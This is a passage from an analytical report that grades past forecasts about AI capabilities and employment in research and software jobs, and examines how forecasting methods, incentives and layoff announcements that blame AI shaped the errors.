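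Their Brier score of 0.19 also beats the simplest alternatives. Predicting that none of the 32 tasks would become feasible would have scored 0.31. Giving every task a 31 percent chance, which would have required knowing in advance that ten would succeed, would have scored 0.21. The researchers therefore had some idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled their predicted dates at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31.

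The researchers were less accurate about particular fields. Levermore thought that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and in robotics. Developers spend most of their time at a keyboard writing text and code, and scientists spend a good part of theirs that way, so the average score makes the forecasts that matter most for technical jobs look more accurate than they were.

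Levermore rounded probabilities down, which makes the researchers look more cautious than they were. A researcher who gave a task a 10 percent chance in three years and 50 percent in ten counted as giving it 10 percent at five and a half years. However, the survey's wording may have made them look bolder. Asked when there would be an even chance of AI writing a top-forty hit, the median researcher said ten years. Asked for the chance that AI could do it within ten years, the median answer was 27.5 percent. Levermore scored only answers to the first kind of question. In a sample of ten tasks, the second kind gave later dates for five and earlier dates for two.

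Levermore did not score the second set of answers because none of their dates had arrived. The shortest forecasts looked ten years ahead, to 2026, so someone could now score those too.

These results don't show that the same researchers can forecast further ahead. Their median date for human-level AI was 2056, and Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over five years also forecast well over 40 years.

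### Scientists' work and research jobs

Capability forecasts like these, and most forecasts about AI in research, don't include job numbers. A laboratory that achieved the research speed-up described in AI 2027, for example, could employ fewer researchers or attempt more research.

The best recent evidence on which of those is happening comes from a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026, in *AI in Science*). The scientists thought AI was saving them nearly seven hours a week on average, about a sixth of a 40-hour week, and nearly half of them used it every day.

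Although AI saved respondents time, about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. A laboratory in that position has a reason to hire people who run experiments. The same pattern appeared in software, where Chen and Stratton found that coding agents led to more code but no significant rise in finished work.

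The seven-hour figure is probably too high, because the scientists estimated their own savings and Google sells the tools. Developers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own savings. The answers about backlogs are probably more reliable, since a scientist can see a list of untested ideas getting longer, but the list may be growing only because AI makes weak ideas easy to produce.

Official figures on research jobs mostly stop in 2024. American universities and other research institutions employed 69,877 postdoctoral researchers that year, the most on record and 6.1 percent more than in 2023, according to NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026). Postdoctoral jobs are temporary research posts for people who have just finished a doctorate, so the record could mean that research was expanding or that graduates couldn't find permanent work.

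The survey of new graduates supports the second explanation. Between 2023 and 2024 the share of doctoral graduates with a definite job fell in every broad field of science and engineering, including by 6 percentage points in physical sciences and mathematics and 5 points in biology. Among those with a job, the share taking postdoctoral positions rose in most fields. NCSES also reports that industry's share of non-postdoctoral jobs has been falling since at least 2022, after rising for most of the previous two decades. It is hard to blame language models for a decline that began that early, and its timing matches the slump in technology hiring.

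Data science is the occupation closest to research that has a dated official forecast. Some data scientists do research, and many have doctorates. In its latest projection, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow only about 3 percent a year through 2035. If their number keeps growing as fast as it did in the year to May 2025, it will pass the level projected for 2035 within three years. The projection is **still open**, but given the Bureau's record with this occupation, it is more likely to be too low than too high.

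## Methods and incentives behind the errors

The table lists the forecasts graded so far, ordered by method. "Trend" covers forecasts that extend a measured series, often with adjustments, and "judgement" covers opinions without a published model. Similar forecasts by one forecaster share a row.

| Forecaster | Date | Method | Claim | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | Expert labels | Programmers easier to automate than developers | Programmer jobs −70%, developer jobs at least +66% | Met |
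| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | Expert labels | 47% of US workers at high risk | No end date | Not scorable |
| Eloundou and colleagues, other exposure scores | 2018–26 | Ratings | How much of each job AI could do or speed up | No claim about job numbers | Not scorable |
| BLS | 2012–22 | Trend | Programmer jobs +8% | −37% by 2019 | Missed |
| BLS | 2012–22, 2014–24 | Trend | Computer jobs' share rises | Rose 2.6 and 3.6 times as much | Partly met |
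| BLS | 2010s | Trend | Data scientists +23% | +553% | Missed |
| BLS | 2023–33 to 2025–35 | Trend | Developers +10% to +18%, programmers −6% to −10% | Programmers −16% in one year | Still open |
| Zwetsloot and colleagues | 2021 | Trend | Over 77,000 Chinese STEM doctorates in 2025 | About 80,000–89,000 | Met |
| Zwetsloot and colleagues | 2021 | Trend | About 40,000 American ones | Probably about 37,000 | Still open |
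| Gartner | 2023 | Trend | 50% of engineers use AI coding tools by 2027 | 48–91% in 2025 | Met |
| Gartner | 2024, 2025 | Trend | 75%, then 90%, by 2028 | Not due | Still open |
| McKinsey | 2011 | Demand minus supply | US short of 140,000–190,000 analysts by 2018 | Scarcity, size unknown | Partly met |
| IDC | 2021 | Demand minus supply | Developer shortage widens to 4 million by 2025 | US hiring slumped | Missed |
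| Bain | 2025 | Demand minus supply | Half of US AI jobs unfilled in 2027 | Not due | Still open |
| World Economic Forum | 2016 | Employer survey | Computer jobs +3.2% by 2020 | Much faster in the US | Partly met |
| World Economic Forum | 2018, 2020 | Employer survey | More developers and data scientists | More of both in the US | Met |
| World Economic Forum | 2018, 2020 | Employer survey | Machines do 42% of work by 2022, 47% by 2025 | 34% in 2023 | Missed |
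| World Economic Forum | 2016–20 | Employer survey | World job totals, growth in AI specialists | No matching statistics | Not scorable |
| World Economic Forum | 2023, 2025 | Employer survey | Job changes by 2027 and 2030 | Not due | Still open |
| McKinsey | 2025 | Employer survey | 32% of organisations cut staff because of AI | 14% | Missed |
| McKinsey | 2026 | Employer survey | 39% do so in the next year | Not due | Still open |
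| Mann | 2023 | Decomposition | Computer jobs +5.5% by 2025 | +1.6% | Partly met |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Judgement | About 9 of 32 tasks feasible in 5½ years | 10 | Met |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2023 | Judgement | Median computer pay $113,900 in 2025 | About $109,300 | Met |
| Todd | For 2026 | Judgement | No large effect on employment | None in the totals | Met |
| Sondergaard (Gartner) | Before 2018 | Judgement | Machines take a third of jobs by 2025 | US employment grew | Missed |
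| Experts in METR's trial | 2025 | Judgement | AI cuts working time by 38–39% | 19% more time | Missed |
| Developers in METR's trial | 2025 | Judgement | AI cuts working time by 24% | 19% more time | Missed |
| Amodei | 2025 | Judgement | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | About 40% at most | Missed |
| Musk | For 2025 | Judgement | AI smarter than any human | Not on an ordinary reading | Missed |
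| Metaculus forecasters | 2026 | Judgement | Developer jobs −1.4% by 2027, −10.4% by 2035 | Not due | Still open |
| Amodei | 2025, 2026 | Judgement | Half of entry-level office jobs gone by 2030, AI does most software engineering by January 2027 | Not due | Still open |
| Forrester | 2025 | Judgement | Computer science enrolment −20%, hiring time doubles in 2026 | Figures not out | Still open |
| METR's survey respondents | 2026 | Judgement | AI raises the value of their work 2.5 times by March 2027 | Not due | Still open |
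| Gartner | 2017 and before | Judgement | AI adds two million jobs, "robo-bosses" | No statistics | Not scorable |
| IDC | 2023 | Judgement | 90% of organisations "feel the pain" of a skills shortage | No measure | Not scorable |
| Forrester | 2022–24 | Judgement | AI's share of code, team productivity, one failed replacement of developers | No measure | Not scorable |
| Altman | For 2025 | Judgement | AI agents join the workforce | No definition | Not scorable |
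| US security commission | 2021 | Judgement | China could lead in AI within a decade | No measure | Not scorable |
| Researchers polled by Nature | 2025 | Judgement | 75% consider leaving the US | No date | Not scorable |
| Mann, Narayanan and Kapoor | 2023, 2026 | Judgement | Demand for developers may fall by 2030, AI won't replace them | No measure or date | Not scorable |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Scenario | Useful but unreliable coding agents by mid-2025 | As described | Met |
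| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Scenario | AI research 50% faster by early 2026 | Slightly late, then faster | Partly met |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Scenario | "Turmoil" for junior engineers | No measure | Not scorable |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | Scenario | 35–65% chance of AI able to do all office work before 2028 | Not due | Still open |

Of the 45 rows, 23 have a settled grade: eight met, five partly met and ten missed. A small, hand-picked sample can show at most that a method and an error tend to occur together, not that the method caused the error. Even that association is weak. Forecasts based on judgement were met in three of eight settled rows, and those based on all other methods in five of 15. Forecasters also chose different methods for different questions. Everyone who subtracted supply from demand was forecasting a shortage, so their errors may have come from the subject as much as from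 the method.

Of the 15 settled forecasts that did not fully come true, ten overestimated either AI or hiring. Three were underestimates, two of them from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The other two fit neither description.

### How each method went wrong

Extending a trend worked best when forecasters already had early evidence of the outcome. Zwetsloot and colleagues counted students who had already enrolled, and Gartner started from surveys of tools that developers were already trying. The Bureau had less success with programmers because it started from growth in the industries that employed them, not from the occupation's own history.

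Employers described current hiring well but misjudged how fast they would automate. Shortage forecasts magnified small errors in the estimates of supply or demand. Mann's decomposition was also wrong, but anyone can find its mistakes, whereas the public saw little of IDC's analysis beyond the result.

Averaging many people's judgements removes errors that differ from person to person. It may have helped the AI researchers of 2016, whose expected total was only one task too low. It did not help in METR's trial, because nearly all the experts erred in the same direction.

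The scenario writers did well on technology, where they could extend measured trends and name a date. Their claims about jobs were too vague to be proved wrong. Forecasts based on expert labels had a similar weakness, because Frey and Osborne ranked occupations by automation risk but gave no dates, so readers supplied their own deadlines.

### Recurring errors and their counterexamples

Sondergaard counted the jobs machines could do as jobs they would take, and many readers of the 47 percent figure did the same. Frey and Osborne's ranking also rests on technical feasibility, yet it put programmers and developers in the right order. A ranking can be right if feasibility has some influence on jobs, but a count also depends on the speed of adoption and the growth in customers' demand, and an error in either can make it badly wrong.

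Forecasts usually set deadlines that were too early when whole organisations had to change how they worked. Gartner's forecast for coding tools was the exception, because use reached about 50 percent roughly two years before the forecast date. Routinely adding a year or two to every technology forecast would have made this one less accurate.

Poor baselines made Mann's prediction, and apparently IDC's, less accurate. Mann projected from the top of a hiring boom. Zwetsloot and colleagues also had a baseline problem, but their figure for China was close enough that the prediction came true.

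The Bureau allowed for too little new demand when it projected 23 percent growth for data scientists, and the World Economic Forum's respondents did the same for computer jobs in 2016. Mann deliberately included new demand but still overshot, partly because the AI industry hired far fewer people than the calculation implied.

Totals can also hide large changes within them. Todd's forecast of no large effect on employment came true even though the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about a fifth. But narrower forecasts are harder to get right. The Bureau's error for 2014–24 was twice as large for detailed occupations as for the 22 major groups, and its worst miss in the table was for a single occupation.

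### Rewards for standing out

Some forecasters may have reasons to publish a number they don't believe. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who have the same information and agree on how likely each outcome is. Some of their clients follow forecasts closely, while others look only occasionally and go to whoever did best last time.

Suppose 100 forecasters agree that over five years there is a 60 percent chance that developer jobs grow, a 30 percent chance that they stay level and a 10 percent chance that they halve. The forecasters who turn out to be right share the new clients equally. If all 100 predict growth, each can expect 0.6 percent of the clients. If one of them instead predicts that jobs will halve, that forecaster would get all the clients if it happened, and so can expect 10 percent.

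Others then switch, until 60 predict growth, 30 predict no change and 10 predict a collapse. Each can now expect 1 percent, and nobody gains by switching. Ten people are publicly predicting a collapse that all 100 think unlikely.

Twenty years of American growth forecasts from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey give the model some support. In the working-paper version of their study, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1997) found that the average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly made predictions far from it. Those whose pay depended most on publicity deviated the most.

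Other rewards push the opposite way. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, assume that an honest forecaster weighs the general expectation *m* against private evidence *s*:

Honest forecast = (τ × *s* + ν × *m*) / (τ + ν)

Here τ (tau) and ν (nu) measure how reliable the private evidence and the general expectation are. Suppose people generally expect developer jobs to grow by 10 percent, but one forecaster's evidence points to a fall of 20 percent. If both are equally reliable, the honest forecast is a fall of 5 percent.

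In a contest with a single winner, a forecaster does better by exaggerating the predicted fall, because fewer rivals would share the prize. A forecaster who wants a reputation for good information has different incentives, because an audience that takes forecasts at face value will infer the evidence behind the forecast and compare it with what happens.

The forecaster's best guess is a fall of 5 percent, so they have an incentive to pretend that the evidence pointed to that figure. Averaging it with the 10 percent growth everyone already expected gives a forecast of (−5 + 10) / 2, or 2.5 percent growth, which is closer to that expectation than their best guess.

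Audiences eventually see through this, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then become less precise rather than biased. That could help explain claims as vague as "turmoil", though vague forecasts are also easier to write.

When forecasters compete in a contest, the highest forecasts tend to be too high and the lowest too low. The studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite found this pattern among professional forecasters. The AI forecasts look similar. Executives' bold forecasts were too high, and a cautious statistical agency underestimated the growth of computer jobs. But honest overconfidence would produce the same errors, so the pattern doesn't prove that a contest caused them.

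Both models also assume that people compare forecasts with outcomes, which nobody can do for 11 of the 45 rows. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave out forecasters who gain from what their audience does next, as most companies selling AI or advice about it do. Their main model assumes that forecasters can't change the outcome, but Amodei has some control over how much of Anthropic's code AI writes.

### Fame and accuracy

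Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts on political and economic questions. *Ditch the 'Experts'* (Colvin, 2006), a Fortune column on the results, reports that the best experts' forecasts explained no more than 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, while simple extrapolation explained 25 to 30 percent. Education, experience and access to secret information made almost no difference to accuracy, but the more famous experts were less accurate.

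*Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006) itself gives a more modest figure for one step in that chain. People who weighed both sides of an argument had less public exposure, with a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in exposure. Tetlock thinks causation runs both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek attention.

Journalists and politicians also choose whom to quote. *The trouble with experts*, a reply to Tetlock's book, argues that he underrates experts, and that political actors pick out experts' most extreme views and ignore what they agree on. If that is right, the public hears worse forecasts than experts would give as a group.

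The AI forecasts only loosely fit the pattern of well-known forecasters being less accurate. Musk, Amodei and Sondergaard all missed, and the little-known projection of Chinese doctorates came true. But the experts in METR's trial made one of the worst errors in the table, even though they had no public to impress. METR paid them for accuracy, but better incentives can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares.

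### What forecasters sell

The motives below are inferences from what each group sells or does. Few studies test them for AI forecasts.

| Forecaster | Sells or depends on | Reason to overstate | Reason to understate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | AI products, investment | Makes the product look powerful | Avoids public anger and regulation |
| Market research firms | Reports and advice for technology buyers | Urgency brings in clients | Suppliers want calm customers |
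| Consultancies | Advice on hiring and retraining | A bigger gap needs more advice | Little |
| Employers | Investors' and workers' confidence | AI sounds better than weak sales | Fear of blame for replacing people |
| Statistical agencies | Public money and trust | Little | A projection near the past is easy to defend |
| Researchers and campaigners | Attention, grants, readers | A striking number travels further | A sceptic's readers expect scepticism |

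People who can profit from AI make opposite forecasts about jobs, so commercial interest alone does not predict what someone will say. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy think tank, sorts the best-known views into camps. The executives Amodei and Altman are among those who expect AI to replace much office work within roughly a decade, while the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan expect it to create more work than it removes.

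Amodei's warnings about jobs also make odd advertising. Tawil quotes him as willing to "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully replacing the lost ones, which gives voters and governments a reason to restrain his company. The forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, which has already missed, suits a seller of coding tools much better.

Sellers can benefit from other people's forecasts too. Companies that supply developers or low-code tools repeated IDC's shortage figure, which gave their customers a reason to buy. Horses for Sources says technology suppliers love hype about automation because it persuades clients to invest. But Gartner served the same market when it forecast that machines would take a third of jobs and when it forecast a net gain, so its clients' interests can't explain both forecasts.

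### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies announcing layoffs have similar motives, and people use their explanations as evidence when judging job forecasts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks announced US job cuts and the reasons employers give. According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 160 percent more than a year earlier.

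AI's share of all cuts rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent, partly because the total fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total at 692,510, down 41 percent.

A single announcement can greatly change the monthly count of job cuts blamed on AI. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Procter & Gamble said that month that it would cut its product-supply staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, so Procter & Gamble's multiyear plan probably accounts for much of the jump.

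Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) stresses that the count is not an independent measure of what caused each cut. Employers may prefer to blame AI because it makes a layoff look like progress. The research firm Oxford Economics suspects that some employers are presenting layoffs that stem from past over-hiring as good news (Fortune, 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor call this "AI washing" and give examples. The payments company Block attributed 4,000 layoffs to AI after more than tripling its staff during the pandemic. Snap cited AI for about 1,000 job cuts that followed an activist investor's campaign for savings, and 150 of those were in its augmented reality division rather than spread across the jobs AI does best. They also cite a survey in which 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted emphasizing AI because that explanation is better received than financial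 trouble.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they found the same pattern in every software layoff they examined. They have argued for years that AI will spread slowly, so other researchers should check the cases. The financial pressures they describe, however, are on the public record.

Since March 2025, New York has asked companies filing notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one, Nespresso, had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, or 0.2 percent. But a company has less reason to mention AI on a government form than in a letter to shareholders, since the form could bring awkward questions. The New York figure is therefore probably too low, and Challenger's 21 percent is probably too high.

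AI seems to reduce employment mainly through slower hiring, as Hosseini and Lichtinger found for junior staff. This undermines the claims of mass layoffs, but it also means that even accurate layoff figures may miss much of AI's effect.

Fortune (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs found no link between AI exposure and job outcomes across the economy. But companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others. These companies may need fewer people because of AI, or they may be using AI as a respectable reason for a hiring freeze.

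Forecasts can also cause some of the losses they predict. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, published in Harvard Business Review, in which 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. So the 14 percent of organisations that told McKinsey that AI had reduced their headcount may include some that cut staff because they believed the forecasts.

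### Forecasters who grade themselves

Few forecasters in the table have published a full record of their own results. By comparison, the State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025.

The success rate is 48 percent if partial hits count for nothing and 67 percent if they count in full. The headline figure of 57 percent is based on counting each as half a hit. The weighting matters most for the predictions made in 2025, of which two were hits, five partial and three misses. The people who made the predictions also decide what counts as partial, although they publish a reason for each verdict so that others can object.

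The State of AI Report argues that its predictions shouldn't be compared to a coin toss, because most of them concern unusual events. That is fair, but the report gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell how surprising each correct prediction was.

Its predictions scored highest on companies' products and adoption, at 75 percent after half credit, and lowest on geopolitics and investment, at 38 percent each. Its authors describe most of their misses as errors of timing, not direction. In 2018, for example, they expected access to Asian chip makers to become part of the US–China trade dispute within a year, but that didn't happen until 2022.

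The website AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to make forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the survey. Most of the questions had numerical answers, so scoring them took less judgment.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
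| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

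The median forecast was more accurate than a prediction of no change on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but less accurate on public concern, which barely changed. Some respondents had expected AI's effects on the job market to alarm the public within the year.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because its starting figure for OpenAI came from August 2024. With year-end figures, the companies' combined baseline would have been about $6.4 billion. Even the respondents who expected revenue to triple would then have predicted only $19.2 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold. The forecasters underestimated AI sales by almost half, even though they were far more optimistic about AI than most people.

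The forecasters' wider beliefs about AI made little difference to their scores. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and they scored about as well as those who expected it later. The later group's lead was small enough to be chance.
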